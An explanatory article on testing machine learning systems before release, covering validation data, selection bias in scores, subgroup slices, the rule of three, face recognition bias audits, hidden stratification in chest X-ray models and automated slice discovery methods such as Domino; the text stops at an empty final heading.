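# Finding the failures of machine learning systems before release, and what validation data can show

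## Why developers look for failures before release, and what validation data is

A machine learning system is a program that gets its behaviour from examples instead of rules written by a programmer. To build one that detects eye disease, developers collect photographs of retinas that doctors have labelled as healthy or diseased, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers inside a model until its answers mostly match the labels. The model often has many millions of these numbers, and developers cannot tell from reading them how it will handle a photograph from a new clinic, so they test it. They hold back some labelled examples from training, called *validation data*, and run the trained model on them. They then compare its answers with the labels and look for kinds of input that it repeatedly gets wrong.

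Developers search for *failure modes*. A failure mode is a distinct way in which a system goes wrong, described well enough that someone can look for it again. "The detector misses early disease in photographs from an older type of camera" describes a failure mode, but "the detector is sometimes wrong" is too vague. Errors that recur on inputs with a shared feature are called *systematic failures*, while other errors are scattered at random. Nobody can predict which patient a random error will affect, but a developer who knows about the problem with the older camera can retrain the model, warn clinics that own one, or decline to sell to them.

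### The case for searching early

A doctor who misreads a certain kind of photograph harms that doctor's own patients, and a colleague with different habits may catch the mistake. But if a company sells one detector to a thousand clinics, all of them will tend to miss the same sort of patient, and checking with another copy won't help because it will give the same answer. Some of the damage is also permanent, since a later software update can't restore the sight of someone whose treatment started two years late.

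Users have difficulty noticing patterns in a system's failures. A clinic discovers the patients its system missed one at a time, often long after the event, and each case looks like bad luck. Finding the pattern requires collecting many cases, learning how each turned out, and sorting them by the relevant feature. A developer with well-labelled validation data can do this before any patient depends on the system.

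Developers also look for failures before release because at that point they can still decide on their own to hold a model back. After release, customers have reorganised their work around the product and perhaps dropped the older method, and some will prefer a flawed tool to none. Developers can also sometimes limit a model to certain uses instead of withholding it. Stanford AI Lab's *Discovering systematic errors with cross-modal embeddings* gives the example of a diagnostic model that does worse on younger patients. It probably should not go to a children's hospital, but it might still serve adults.

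People who would benefit from a good model have to wait while its developers test it, so the case for looking for failures before release is weakest for products whose errors are small and easy to reverse, such as film recommendations. The case also depends on tests that resemble real use. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in *International AI Safety Report* that reliable testing of general-purpose models before release has become harder, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected. Some developers argue that real use reveals more failures than tests do. Even if they are right, a failure found in testing usually does less harm than the same failure found later.

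### How developers divide the data

Developers usually divide labelled data into three parts. The training procedure uses *training data* to set the model's numbers. A model can score well on this data by memorising the answers, so a high score is weak evidence of how it will do on new cases. Developers use *tuning data* to make choices such as which design to keep, when to stop training, and how suspicious a photograph must look before the system raises an alarm. They leave *final test data* untouched until they have made those choices, then use it for one last estimate of how well the system handles new cases.

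Validation data, in the broad sense, is data kept out of training and used to judge a model before release. It includes both tuning data and final test data. Many engineers use "validation set" to mean only the tuning data, and some laws have their own definitions.

When developers divide the data, they have to account for whatever makes examples resemble one another. If a patient's left eye is in the training data and the right eye is in the final test, a model can get the right eye correct partly because it was trained on the left. To learn how the detector will do on new patients, developers therefore put all of a patient's photographs in the same part. To learn how it will do in new hospitals, they need to keep all the data from some hospitals out of training.

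Developers keep two parts of the data for judging models because the highest score on the part used to choose a model is likely to be inflated by luck. Suppose a team trains 20 candidate models and, unknown to the team, each would be right on exactly 90% of all possible photographs. On a tuning set of 1,000 photographs, luck typically moves a score by about 0.95 percentage points (the standard error, √(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000)). The highest of 20 independent draws lies, on average, nearly 1.9 standard errors above the true value, so the model the team keeps would score about 91.8% although it is no better than the other 19. With 100 candidates, the winner would score about 92.4%. On fresh photographs, either winner would average 90%.

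Real candidates tend to fail on the same examples, which makes the inflation smaller than in this calculation. More data also reduces it. With 10,000 tuning photographs, the best of the 20 would score about 90.6%. But the score used to pick the best candidate still overstates how well that candidate performs.

Final test data loses its value in the same way once developers use it to make choices about the model. A team that checks the final score, dislikes it, changes the model and checks again is using its final test data for tuning.

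### What the usual scores measure

A detector typically gives each photograph a number, and its developers set a threshold above which it raises an alarm. *Sensitivity* is the share of true cases it finds. *Positive predictive value* is the share of its alarms that are correct. A detector can do well on one measure and badly on the other. For example, a detector might have a sensitivity of 90% and raise a false alarm on 5% of healthy people. Among 1,000 patients of whom 100 are ill, it finds 90 and wrongly flags 45, so its positive predictive value is about 67%. Among 1,000 patients of whom only 10 are ill, it finds 9 and wrongly flags about 50, so its positive predictive value drops to about 15%.

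Positive predictive value can be high even when the people sought are rare, if false alarms are rarer still. According to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, 2,067 of the 2,077 alerts from the London Metropolitan Police's live face recognition cameras in 2024–25 were correct, a positive predictive value of 99.5%. This figure doesn't measure sensitivity, the share of wanted people passing the cameras who triggered an alert.

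The *AUC* (area under the curve) is the chance that a model scores a random true case above a random non-case, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If two ill patients score 0.9 and 0.6, and three healthy ones score 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the ill patient has the higher score in five of the six pairs of one ill and one healthy patient, and the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. The AUC is convenient for ranking models because it does not require choosing a threshold, but a clinic cannot work out from it how many patients the detector will miss at the threshold the clinic uses.

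In the example with 1,000 patients, the detector's positive predictive value fell sharply because illness became rarer, although the detector had not changed. Such a difference between the data a model was built or tested on and the data it is used on is called a *distribution shift*. Cameras, customs and the mix of patients can also change, and these changes can lower sensitivity as well as positive predictive value.

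### What an average hides

A *slice* is a group of examples that share a feature, such as all the photographs from one type of camera. Suppose the validation data for the eye-disease detector contains 1,000 true cases, 800 photographed with a new camera and 200 with an old one. The detector finds 768 of the cases from the new camera (96%) and 120 of those from the old one (60%). In total it finds 888, an average sensitivity of 88.8%.

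Now a region buys the detector in which the proportions are reversed. Out of 1,000 true cases, 200 come from the new camera and 800 from the old, and the detector finds 192 and 480 of them. Its sensitivity is 67.2%. Nothing about the model has changed, and each of the two slice figures is as accurate as before. Only the weights are different:

average sensitivity = (share of cases in slice A × sensitivity in A) + (share in slice B × sensitivity in B)

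A developer could have predicted the 67.2% from the region's camera inventory and the two slice figures, but not from the inventory and the 88.8% average alone, because a detector that finds 88.8% of cases with either camera has the same average. Relying on the average can also lead to bad development decisions. A team that went by the average alone would ship an update that raises the new-camera figure from 96% to 98% but lowers the old-camera figure from 60% to 54%, because the average on the original data would rise to 89.2%.

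The obvious remedy is to report results by slice, but this has two problems. First, someone has to think of the slice and have the labels for it. A team that did not record camera types, for example, cannot sort results by them. Second, a team that checks several hundred slices will find some that look bad purely by luck, for the same reason that the best of 20 equal models looks good. A weak slice found in a wide search therefore needs a second check on data that was not used to find it.

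### What a clean result proves

Slices are often small, and a small slice may show no failures at all. How much comfort should that give? If the true failure rate is *p* and the cases are independent, the chance of getting through *n* cases without a single failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The convention is to ask how high *p* could be before a clean run became a surprise, meaning an event with a chance below 5%:

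(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is close to 3/*n*.

By the *rule of three*, finding no failures in 100 cases puts the 95% upper bound on the failure rate near 3%, and finding none in 3,000 puts it near one in a thousand. For a system that handles a million requests a day, a rate of one in a thousand means 1,000 failures daily. To bring the bound down to one in a million, a developer would need about three million cases without a failure. The 95% means that if the true rate were above the bound, a test of this size would find at least one failure more than 95% of the time.

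The rule assumes that the cases are independent, so ten photographs of one patient do not count as ten cases. It also assumes that the cases are representative of those the system will meet, which is not true under distribution shift. Whoever checks the answers must be able to recognise a failure when they see it, and the developers must not have tuned the model on the same cases. The number *n* must include only cases in the group that the claim is about. If a system has no failures on 5,000 photographs, of which 50 came from the old camera, the bound is 0.06% for the mixture and 6% for the old camera.

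### Gender Shades

The same arithmetic applied to face analysis products already on sale. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) reported tests they ran in April and May 2017 on three services, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++, that labelled photographed faces female or male. They built their own benchmark (a fixed set of test examples) from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose these countries for the balance of men and women in parliament and for the range of skin colour. A dermatologist assigned each face to one of the six types of the Fitzpatrick scale, a medical classification of skin, and Buolamwini and Gebru counted types I to III as lighter and IV to VI as darker.

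The table gives the share of faces that each service labelled wrongly, as Buolamwini and Gebru measured it.

| Service | All faces | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the benchmark but more than 60% of each service's errors. Sorting the results by one feature at a time would have obscured this. Face++ was almost never wrong on darker-skinned men, but its 16.5% error rate on all darker-skinned faces suggests a problem with dark skin in general.

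The gap in error rates remained when Buolamwini and Gebru repeated the comparison within South Africa, whose portraits were of good and even quality. They checked this because portraits from the African parliaments tended to have lower resolution and more varied poses than those from Europe, which could have contributed to the gap. Error rates for darker-skinned women in South Africa ran from 23.8% to 36.0%, while all three services made no errors on lighter-skinned women there. But that group had only about 27 women, so the rule of three puts the upper bound on its error rate near 11%. On the roughly 300 lighter-skinned women in the full benchmark, IBM's error rate was 7.1%.

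The audit shows where the errors occur but not why. Buolamwini and Gebru noted that skin colour itself may not be the cause, since it may correlate with face shapes or styles of dress and hair that were rare in the training data. The companies had not disclosed that data or published scores on existing benchmarks, so outsiders could not tell whether the companies had known of the weakness.

The benchmarks then in use would have made this weakness easy to miss. In IJB-A, a US government benchmark designed for geographic diversity, 79.6% of the 500 people had lighter skin and 22 people (4.4%) were darker-skinned women. In Adience, a benchmark for classifying sex and age, 86.2% had lighter skin. An earlier estimate put Labeled Faces in the Wild, long the standard test for face recognition, at 77.5% male and 83.5% white. Applying the error rates in the table to IJB-A's mix of people lowers Microsoft's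 overall error from 6.3% to about 2.2% and Face++'s from 10.0% to about 3.3%, even though the error rate for each group stays the same.

### What official tests of face recognition found

Labelling a face as female or male is a different task from face recognition, which compares two photographs and decides whether they show the same person. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, complained that people widely cited *Gender Shades* as evidence about face recognition when it had tested only the labelling task. Their own study, for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tested 189 mostly commercial face recognition algorithms on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people, taken from police, visa, immigration and border files.

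Grother and colleagues found differences between groups in most of the algorithms, chiefly in false positives, where the system matches photographs of two different people. False positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100. False negatives, where the system fails to match two photographs of one person, usually differed by a factor of less than 3. On good-quality application photographs, false positives were most frequent for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia and least frequent for Eastern Europeans. Several algorithms from China had low rates on East Asian faces, which fits the idea that the make-up of the training data matters. Some highly accurate algorithms for searching a database showed no detectable gap in false positives, so the gap is not inherent in the task. They concluded that operators need to know how their particular algorithm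 performs, ideally by testing it on their own images.

Tests since that study still show these differences. NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, a running summary of later tests, notes that gaps in false positives appear even with good photographs and can arise when the training data includes few people from a group. In *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*, Singal (2026) reported in September 2026 that the differences remain in the latest results.

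In Britain, an official test of this kind came long after release. Police forces there can compare a picture of an unknown suspect with about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), the face search was introduced in 2013 and upgraded in 2021, and police run around 25,000 searches a month. The Home Office did not commission the independent test until winter 2023.

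The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, reported the results in *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025). It reused pictures of 401 volunteers that the Metropolitan Police had collected in 2022, and searched for them among about 180,000 custody images. When the person was in the database, the algorithm ranked the right image first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. But when the person was not in the database and the match threshold was 0.8, it returned a false match in 0.04% of searches for white subjects, 4.0% for Asian subjects and 5.5% for Black subjects. The rate was 0.4% for Black men and 9.9% for Black women. The people at risk from a false match are those whose custody photographs the algorithm returns.

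At a stricter threshold of 0.9 there were no false matches, but the algorithm found the right person in only 91.9% of searches. If the 3,914 searches had been independent, the rule of three would put an upper bound of about 0.08% on the false match rate. But they weren't independent, because they used repeated photographs of the same 401 people. Counting people instead of searches raises the bound to about 0.75%, and to 5% for the 60 Black women among the volunteers.

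The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, said in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it had learned of the bias only the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office and the police. Restricting a tool already in use proved difficult. Wilding and Boffey reported in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that forces had complained that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects, and had successfully lobbied to use the system known to be biased.

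The Home Office said that trained staff check every candidate match by eye, and that it had bought a replacement algorithm and had it independently tested before using it. In November 2026 the police inspectorate found that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, and that some investigators did not know they had to treat a match as a lead and not as evidence, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), a summary of the Guardian's coverage.

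## The chest X-ray model that relied on chest drains

The audits of face recognition compared groups that already had names, but developers can't make that comparison for a group that nobody has recorded. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019), Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues found such a group in the test data for a model that reads chest X-rays.

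The model was built to detect pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, which happens when air leaks into the space between the lung and the chest wall. The usual treatment is a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out and is easy to see on an X-ray. The images came from ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 X-rays from 30,805 patients. Software had extracted labels for 14 conditions from radiologists' reports, and none recorded whether the patient had a drain.

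The model's overall AUC of 0.87 matched the published result for the system it reproduced. Luke Oakden-Rayner, a radiologist, looked through its errors and noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it missed had no drain. He then labelled the collapsed lungs in the test set by whether a drain was visible, and the team scored the two groups separately.

| Measure | All collapsed lungs | With a drain | Without a drain |
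|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.77 |
| Sensitivity, at a threshold where half of the non-cases raise an alarm | 94% | 99% | 85% |
| Positive predictive value | not given | 90% | 60% |

A patient with a drain already has a diagnosis and a treatment. The model was weakest on patients without drains, who are in the most danger because an untreated pneumothorax can kill. A hospital that used the model to screen new arrivals would see mostly patients without drains, so the overall score would overstate the model's accuracy there, as with the region that owned mostly old cameras.

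### How sure is the drain explanation?

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues counted drains in 80% of the positive test cases, but the true share may be lower. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) used later hand-made labels and found drains in 1,692 of 2,665 positive test images, or 63%. On either count, most of the positive cases had already been treated. The two teams may not have used the same test images, but the lower share fits the 2019 scores better. If cases with and without drains are ranked against the same non-cases, the overall AUC is the average of the two groups' AUCs, weighted by their shares. That average is 0.91 with 80% drains and 0.88 with 63%, which is closer to the reported 0.87.

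A more serious doubt is whether the drain caused the gap at all. Untreated collapses are often small, and radiologists miss them too, so the model might do worse on them because they are harder to see. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues acknowledged that this could exaggerate the gap.

Later evidence suggests that drains matter even when the collapses are roughly equal in size. *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models* (Li, Dapamede and colleagues, 2025) tested eight large pre-trained image models on the smallest quarter of the collapsed lungs in another public dataset. Before any further training of the image models themselves, they found 84% to 97% of the cases with a chest drain but only 44% to 58% of those without. When the models also had to outline the collapsed area, all eight did badly, but seven did slightly better on cases without a drain. Because those cases were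 no harder to outline, the models were probably detecting the drain. Further training helped some of the models, and the best then found 72% of the small collapses without drains.

The gap varies between models. Pedersen and colleagues trained a simple classifier on top of MedCLIP, a model built from medical images and reports, and measured an AUC of 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without. MedCLIP may depend less on drains than the 2019 model did. But the choice of non-cases could also explain the small gap. The team had drain labels for the non-cases too, so they could have ranked patients with drains only against other patients with drains. In that comparison, detecting a drain does not improve the AUC, so the AUC will not show that a model relies on drains.

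### Hidden stratification and its causes

*Hidden stratification* means that a class such as "collapsed lung" contains distinct groups that the labels do not separate.

Oakden-Rayner and Dunnmon, in *Improving Medical AI Safety by Addressing Hidden Stratification*, explain the danger with a hypothetical cancer test in which doctors and a model each find 95% of tumours. If 5% of the tumours are of a rare, aggressive type, the model could miss all of these, find all the others and still score 95%. Doctors with the same score would probably make different mistakes, because they are trained to watch for the aggressive type. Training a model on the single label "cancer" gives it no information about which misses do the most harm.

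Oakden-Rayner and colleagues proposed four reasons why a model might do badly on a hidden group:

- The group is rare, so the model sees few examples in training.
- Its labels are often wrong.
- The features that distinguish it are subtle.
- Cases outside the group carry a misleading clue, as the drains did, and the group lacks it.

They tested the effects of rarity and wrong labels on CIFAR-100, a standard collection of 60,000 everyday images in 20 broad classes, each containing five kinds of thing. They trained a model to predict only the broad classes, then scored each kind separately. Accuracy on the worst kind in a class could be more than 30 percentage points below the class average. When they removed 75% of the dolphins from the training data, accuracy on dolphins fell from 78% to 64%, while accuracy on the whole class of marine mammals fell only from 69% to 65%. When they gave a quarter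 of the mountain images random wrong labels, accuracy on mountains fell from 90% to 73%, and accuracy on their class fell from 87% to 82%.

### Labelling groups in advance

One way to look for hidden groups is to list the ones that might matter and have an expert label them in the test data. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call this *schema completion*. They tried it on a model that detected hip fractures in X-rays from the Royal Adelaide Hospital in Australia with an AUC of 0.994.

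The model found 98.1% of the 643 fractures. It found 91.1% of the 81 cervical fractures, which break the neck of the thigh bone, and 90.0% of the 38 fractures that the radiologist had labelled as subtle. Both rates were significantly below the overall rate. The AUCs for these groups did not differ significantly from the overall AUC, so a team that compared only AUCs would have missed the lower detection rates at the threshold the model would use in practice.

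How much can 38 fractures tell anyone? No whole number out of 38 gives exactly 90.0%, and the nearest is 34, or 89.5%. The Wilson interval, a standard measure of uncertainty for a proportion, contains every true sensitivity *p* that lies close enough to this result:

|34/38 − *p*| ≤ 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/38)

Solving for *p* gives a range from 76% to 96%, so the model might miss one subtle fracture in 24 or almost one in four. The same calculation for all 643 fractures gives 97% to 99%. This is fairly good evidence that the model is less reliable at detecting subtle fractures, but the size of the problem is very uncertain.

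Narrowing the range to about three points on either side would take roughly 385 subtle fractures. These made up 6% of the total, so a team collecting cases at random would need about 6,500 fractures to get that many. Oakden-Rayner and Dunnmon recommend deliberately collecting extra cases from the small group, which takes much less work.

The team also labelled groups in MURA, a public collection of arm and hand X-rays that radiologists had marked as normal or abnormal. They trained a model on 13,942 cases and tested it on 714, where its overall AUC was 0.91. The table shows their results and the AUC for fractures, which Oakden-Rayner and colleagues give in a longer version of the study.

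| Type of abnormality | Share of abnormal X-rays | Share that the original labels marked as abnormal | Model's AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metal implants | 11% | 85% | 0.98 |
| Fractures | 30% | 92% | 0.86 |
| Degenerative joint disease | 43% | 60% | 0.76 |

Here the most common group had the worst score and the rarest had the best. Metal is bright and obvious on an X-ray, while worn joints look much like normal ones, and 40% of the worn joints were originally labelled normal. The team suspected that radiologists often leave unimportant findings out of their reports. They also thought this failure was unlikely to harm anyone, because degenerative disease is rarely urgent or unexpected. Deciding whether a model's low score on a group matters takes medical knowledge.

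Labelling in advance depends on someone thinking of the right groups. A list of types of collapsed lung might well omit drains, because they are a treatment and not a form of the disease. The list can also grow without end. Oakden-Rayner and Dunnmon mention a skin cancer dataset with more than 2,000 diagnoses that still had no label for the ink marks doctors draw on skin, although such marks had caused similar models to fail. They propose that professional bodies draw up a short list for each task, limited to groups that are both medically dangerous and likely to cause trouble for a model. A developer of a pneumothorax detector would then have to report its results on patients without drains.

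### Having an expert review the errors

*Error auditing* revealed the drain problem. In this method, an expert examines the cases a model got wrong and looks for something they share that the correct cases lack. The expert doesn't need a list of groups beforehand and has to label only the groups that look suspicious.

The method depends on what the reviewer can see. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues warn that an auditor may overlook a rare group even if the model fails on nearly all of it, because the group accounts for few of the total errors. A pattern must also be visible in the number of images one person can review. The absence of drains could be noticed because drains are conspicuous and cases without them made up a large part of the misses.

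Researchers later audited a hip fracture model trained on X-rays from the same Adelaide hospital. Health Imaging's *Researchers cite safety concerns after uncovering 'harmful behavior' of fracture-detecting AI model* reports that the model had an AUC of 0.994 on 200 fractures and 200 other X-rays, against 0.969 for five radiologists. But the audit found mistakes that would prevent safe use, according to MobiHealthNews. Comparing the model's average scores with those of doctors had not revealed them. The University of Adelaide's *Algorithmic audit for safer medical AI systems* (2022) reports that the professional college for radiologists in Australia and New Zealand was adding audits to its practice standards.

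### Clustering, and where it failed

Expert time is expensive, so the 2019 team also tried an automatic method. Just before a model gives its answer, it reduces each image to a list of numbers, and images it treats as similar have similar lists. The team used k-means, a simple algorithm that sorts such lists into clusters around central points. They ran it on the test images within one class, dividing them into between two and five clusters. For each number of clusters, they considered only clusters with more than 100 images and picked the two whose error rates differed most. From these pairs, they kept the one whose centres were furthest apart.

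This worked well for collapsed lungs. Drains appeared in 84% of the images in the low-error cluster and 17% of those in the high-error cluster. Someone comparing the two sets would have had a good chance of noticing the difference.

Clustering failed on the limb X-rays. Metal implants made up 29% of the high-error cluster and 26% of the low-error one, and degenerative disease made up 12% and 8%, respectively. Neither difference would have led a reviewer to the weak group. Degenerative disease accounted for 43% of abnormal X-rays overall, which suggests that most images showing it were in neither cluster. Clustering can separate a group only if the model's internal representation distinguishes it from other images, and worn joints that resemble normal ones may not form a cluster. Later software for automated slice discovery uses richer information than k-means does.

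### What the test data lacked

The drains had been visible on the test set's X-rays from the start, and the same test set contained the model's errors. To connect the two, the team needed a radiologist to label each collapsed-lung case for whether a drain was present, but no new patients or images. *Exploring large scale public medical image datasets* (Oakden-Rayner, 2019) had reviewed about 700 images from the chest and limb collections and urged anyone who publishes such data to inspect it by eye first.

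Researchers have since tried to produce drain labels with less manual work. CheXpert, another large public collection of chest X-rays, has no drain labels. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) describes training a second model on a small labelled subset to recognise drains, then discarding every image on which that model was unsure. That model's AUC was 0.84 on a test of only 60 images. Errors in such labels can blur the comparison the labels are meant to support. Pedersen and colleagues looked at five images in their own data and found that an automatic labeller had missed a visible drain in three. This sample is too small to estimate an error rate, but the errors are a good reason to check more images.

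The disease labels need checking too. In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, two radiologists examined 120 images from each of two large collections, and each agreed with fewer than 60% of the labels. They also differed from each other on about a fifth of the images, so some of the disagreement with the labels reflects hard cases rather than careless labelling.

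### Groups without records

Hospitals and developers often lack even basic records such as a patient's age or the type of scanner. In one review of AI medical devices approved in the US, fewer than 4% came with information on race or ethnicity and fewer than 19% with results by age group (cited in Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2026, *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*).

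Bissoto and colleagues also showed that good records may not be enough to find a model's failures. They trained a model to detect enlarged hearts using 223,228 chest X-rays with unusually full records. Its sensitivity ranged from 39% to 60% across groups defined by those records, and from 10% to 98% across 15 groups found by software. Part of this wider range arises because the software used the model's own scores to form the groups, so a group of high-scoring images will almost automatically show high sensitivity. On AUC, which does not depend on a threshold, only one of the 15 groups differed significantly from the rest.

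Some of the groups led to recognisable problems. The researchers looked at the images and found that one group that scored badly contained many patients with pacemakers. Others remained unexplained, including two groups with medical devices in the picture. Their sensitivities were 39% and 15%, and nothing in the records accounted for the difference.

In *Beyond Metadata*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) describe CAPRA, a method for estimating missing records. They use a small set of images with known attributes, such as the patient's age group, the camera or the image quality, to train models that predict each attribute from the image alone. They also use this set to correct overconfident predictions. They can then sort images without records into likely groups and see where a diagnostic model fails. They give more weight to attributes that can be predicted reliably and for which the diagnostic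 model's performance differs widely between groups.

On photographs of the retina, the inferred groups matched the true age groups 83% of the time, and most of the benefit came from having records for 2% to 5% of the images. On chest X-rays, CAPRA's groups matched the true direction of the X-ray beam for 70.5% of images, against 72.2% for a simpler method that grouped images by appearance. The researchers also used the inferred groups to retrain diagnostic models. Accuracy on the worst group improved in 14 of 15 comparisons and fell in the other, which was on chest X-rays. Average performance fell in four of the 15.

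CAPRA still needs someone to choose the attributes and label them on the small set. For chest X-rays, its developers chose sex, age, frontal or side view, and beam direction. They did not include drains, so that version of CAPRA would not have sorted patients by whether they had one.

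## Software that searches validation data for weak groups

Unlike CAPRA, slice discovery software searches for weak groups without a list of attributes. It takes a model and its validation data and returns sets of examples on which the model does badly. A person then tries to describe what the examples in each set share.

### The slice discovery problem

Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, stated the problem formally. The software receives a trained model and a set of labelled examples. The data contains weak slices that nobody has labelled, and each is united by a concept that an expert would recognise. A slice *S* is weak if

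accuracy inside *S* < accuracy outside *S* − ε

where ε is a margin that depends on the application. The software returns several *slicing functions*, written ψ. Each function takes an example and its label and gives 1 if the example belongs to a group and 0 if it does not. The search succeeds if, for every weak slice *S*, at least one function satisfies

P(example is in *S* | ψ = 1) > β

With β set to 0.8, a function would find the old-camera slice of the eye-disease data if more than 80% of the photographs it picked came from the old camera.

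This condition does not measure how much of the slice a function covers or penalise functions that match no weak slice. Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, measure both. Coverage matters because a developer who sees a group of "zebras with people" may not realise that the model is bad at all zebras. The *false discovery rate* is the share of returned groups that match no real weakness. Calculating it requires a complete list of the model's weaknesses, which nobody has for a real model. Plumb and colleagues therefore generated simple pictures of shapes and trained models to detect squares, using wrong labels for chosen combinations, such as a square with a circle.

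### How Domino works

Domino first turns each example into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that is similar for similar examples. It uses networks trained on pairs of inputs and text. CLIP, for example, was trained on images and their captions, so a photograph of a snowy road and the words "snowy road" get similar lists. For X-rays and recordings of brain activity, the text came from doctors' reports.

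Domino then fits a *mixture model*, which treats the data as a blend of groups and looks for the groups that make the data most probable. It maximises

Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(Sⱼ) × P(zᵢ | Sⱼ) × P(yᵢ | Sⱼ)^γ × P(ŷᵢ | Sⱼ)^γ

The outer sum runs over the validation examples and the inner one over the groups. The four factors are:

- P(Sⱼ), the share of all examples that belong to group *j*.
- P(zᵢ | Sⱼ), how well the example's embedding *z* fits the group, whose embeddings form a bell-shaped cloud around a centre.
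- P(yᵢ | Sⱼ), how common the example's true label *y* is in the group.
- P(ŷᵢ | Sⱼ), how common the model's answer *ŷ* is in the group.

The last two factors make the method sensitive to errors. Suppose the model misses a tumour in an image that looks equally typical of two groups of the same size. In both groups, 90% of the images show tumours. The model answers "healthy" for 80% of the images in group A and 10% of those in group B. With γ = 1, the label and answer factors multiply to 0.72 for A and 0.09 for B, so the image has an 89% probability of belonging to A. With γ = 2, the probability rises to 98%. With γ = 0, both factors become 1, the probability is 50%, and the method is ordinary clustering by appearance. A higher γ therefore makes the errors within each group more uniform, but the group's members may have less in common.

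To describe a group, Domino averages the embeddings of the group's members and subtracts the average embedding of their most common class. The result represents how the group differs from the rest of its class. Domino compares this result with the embeddings of thousands of phrases and returns the closest phrase. For seizure detectors that did badly on young patients, it returned fragments of doctors' reports that mentioned young age.

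The phrase describes what the examples share, which may not be what caused the errors. In *CB-SLICE*, Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) object that such descriptions come from an outside network with no connection to how the tested model reaches its answers. Their method works on models that first predict named concepts, such as "dark skin" or "asymmetry", then predict the diagnosis from those concepts. It groups errors by the concepts the model got wrong, which ties the description to the model's reasoning. But developers can use it only if they built the model this way.

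### A test with planted weaknesses

Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino on 1,235 combinations of a dataset, a model and a known weak slice. Of these, 984 used everyday photographs or faces, 221 used chest X-rays and 30 used recordings of brain activity. The team planted the weaknesses by altering the data before training:

- For a *rare* slice, they removed examples until one subtype made up only 1% to 10% of its class.
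- For a *correlated* slice, they selected examples so that the target went together with some other feature, with a correlation between 0.2 and 0.8.
- For a *mislabelled* slice, they gave wrong labels to between 1% and 30% of one subtype.

If 500 of 1,000 photographs contain a bird, 500 show sky, and the correlation between the two is 0.6, then 400 photographs have both, 400 have neither, 100 have only a bird and 100 have only sky. A model that predicts a bird whenever it detects sky is right on 800 of them, and the other 200 form the weak slice. The team kept a trained model for the test only if its accuracy on the planted slice was at least 10 percentage points lower than elsewhere.

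Domino found the weak slice that the team had planted in 36% of the settings, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. On photographs, the phrase it ranked first to describe the slice was the slice's name or a synonym in 35% to 41% of settings, depending on the type of slice.

The 36% may understate what Domino finds, because a trained model can have real weaknesses besides the planted one, and the test did not count those. On the other hand, every planted slice matched a category that the dataset already recorded, and real weaknesses may not match any recorded category.

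On photographs, general-purpose embeddings beat the tested model's own internal representation by nearly 15 percentage points in *precision at 10*, the share of a group's ten strongest members that belong to the planted slice. The gap was much smaller for correlated slices, because a model that relies on a clue has to represent it internally. This fits the earlier results with k-means, which separated X-rays with and without drains but could not isolate worn joints.

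For correlated slices in photographs, a much simpler method beat Domino's mixture model. It grouped examples only by true label and model answer, putting all false alarms in one group and all misses in another. If a model relies on sky to detect birds, most of its false alarms will be photographs of sky without birds, so this grouping is enough to find them.

*Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (Yu, Zou and colleagues, 2025) compares four methods on the same benchmark. *The Spotlight* (d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues, 2022) describes one of them, Spotlight, a forerunner of Domino. Spotlight searches the model's internal representation for a region where errors are concentrated. PlaneSpot, from Plumb and colleagues, compresses that representation to two dimensions, adds the model's confidence as a third, and clusters the result. Yu and colleagues' own method, MCSD, links each example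 to its nearest neighbours and looks for a set with many errors and many links. The table gives precision at 10.

| Method | Rare slices | Correlated slices | Mislabelled slices |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | 18.1% | 26.1% | 29.4% |
| Spotlight | 28.7% | 32.3% | 43.2% |
| Domino | 52.5% | 36.2% | 51.7% |
| MCSD | 61.1% | 47.4% | 60.6% |

PlaneSpot ranks last here, although it matched or beat several other methods, including Domino, in many of Plumb and colleagues' own experiments. The ranking evidently depends on how the testers plant the weaknesses, so the best method on one benchmark may not be the best on a new product.

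### Whether people draw the right conclusions

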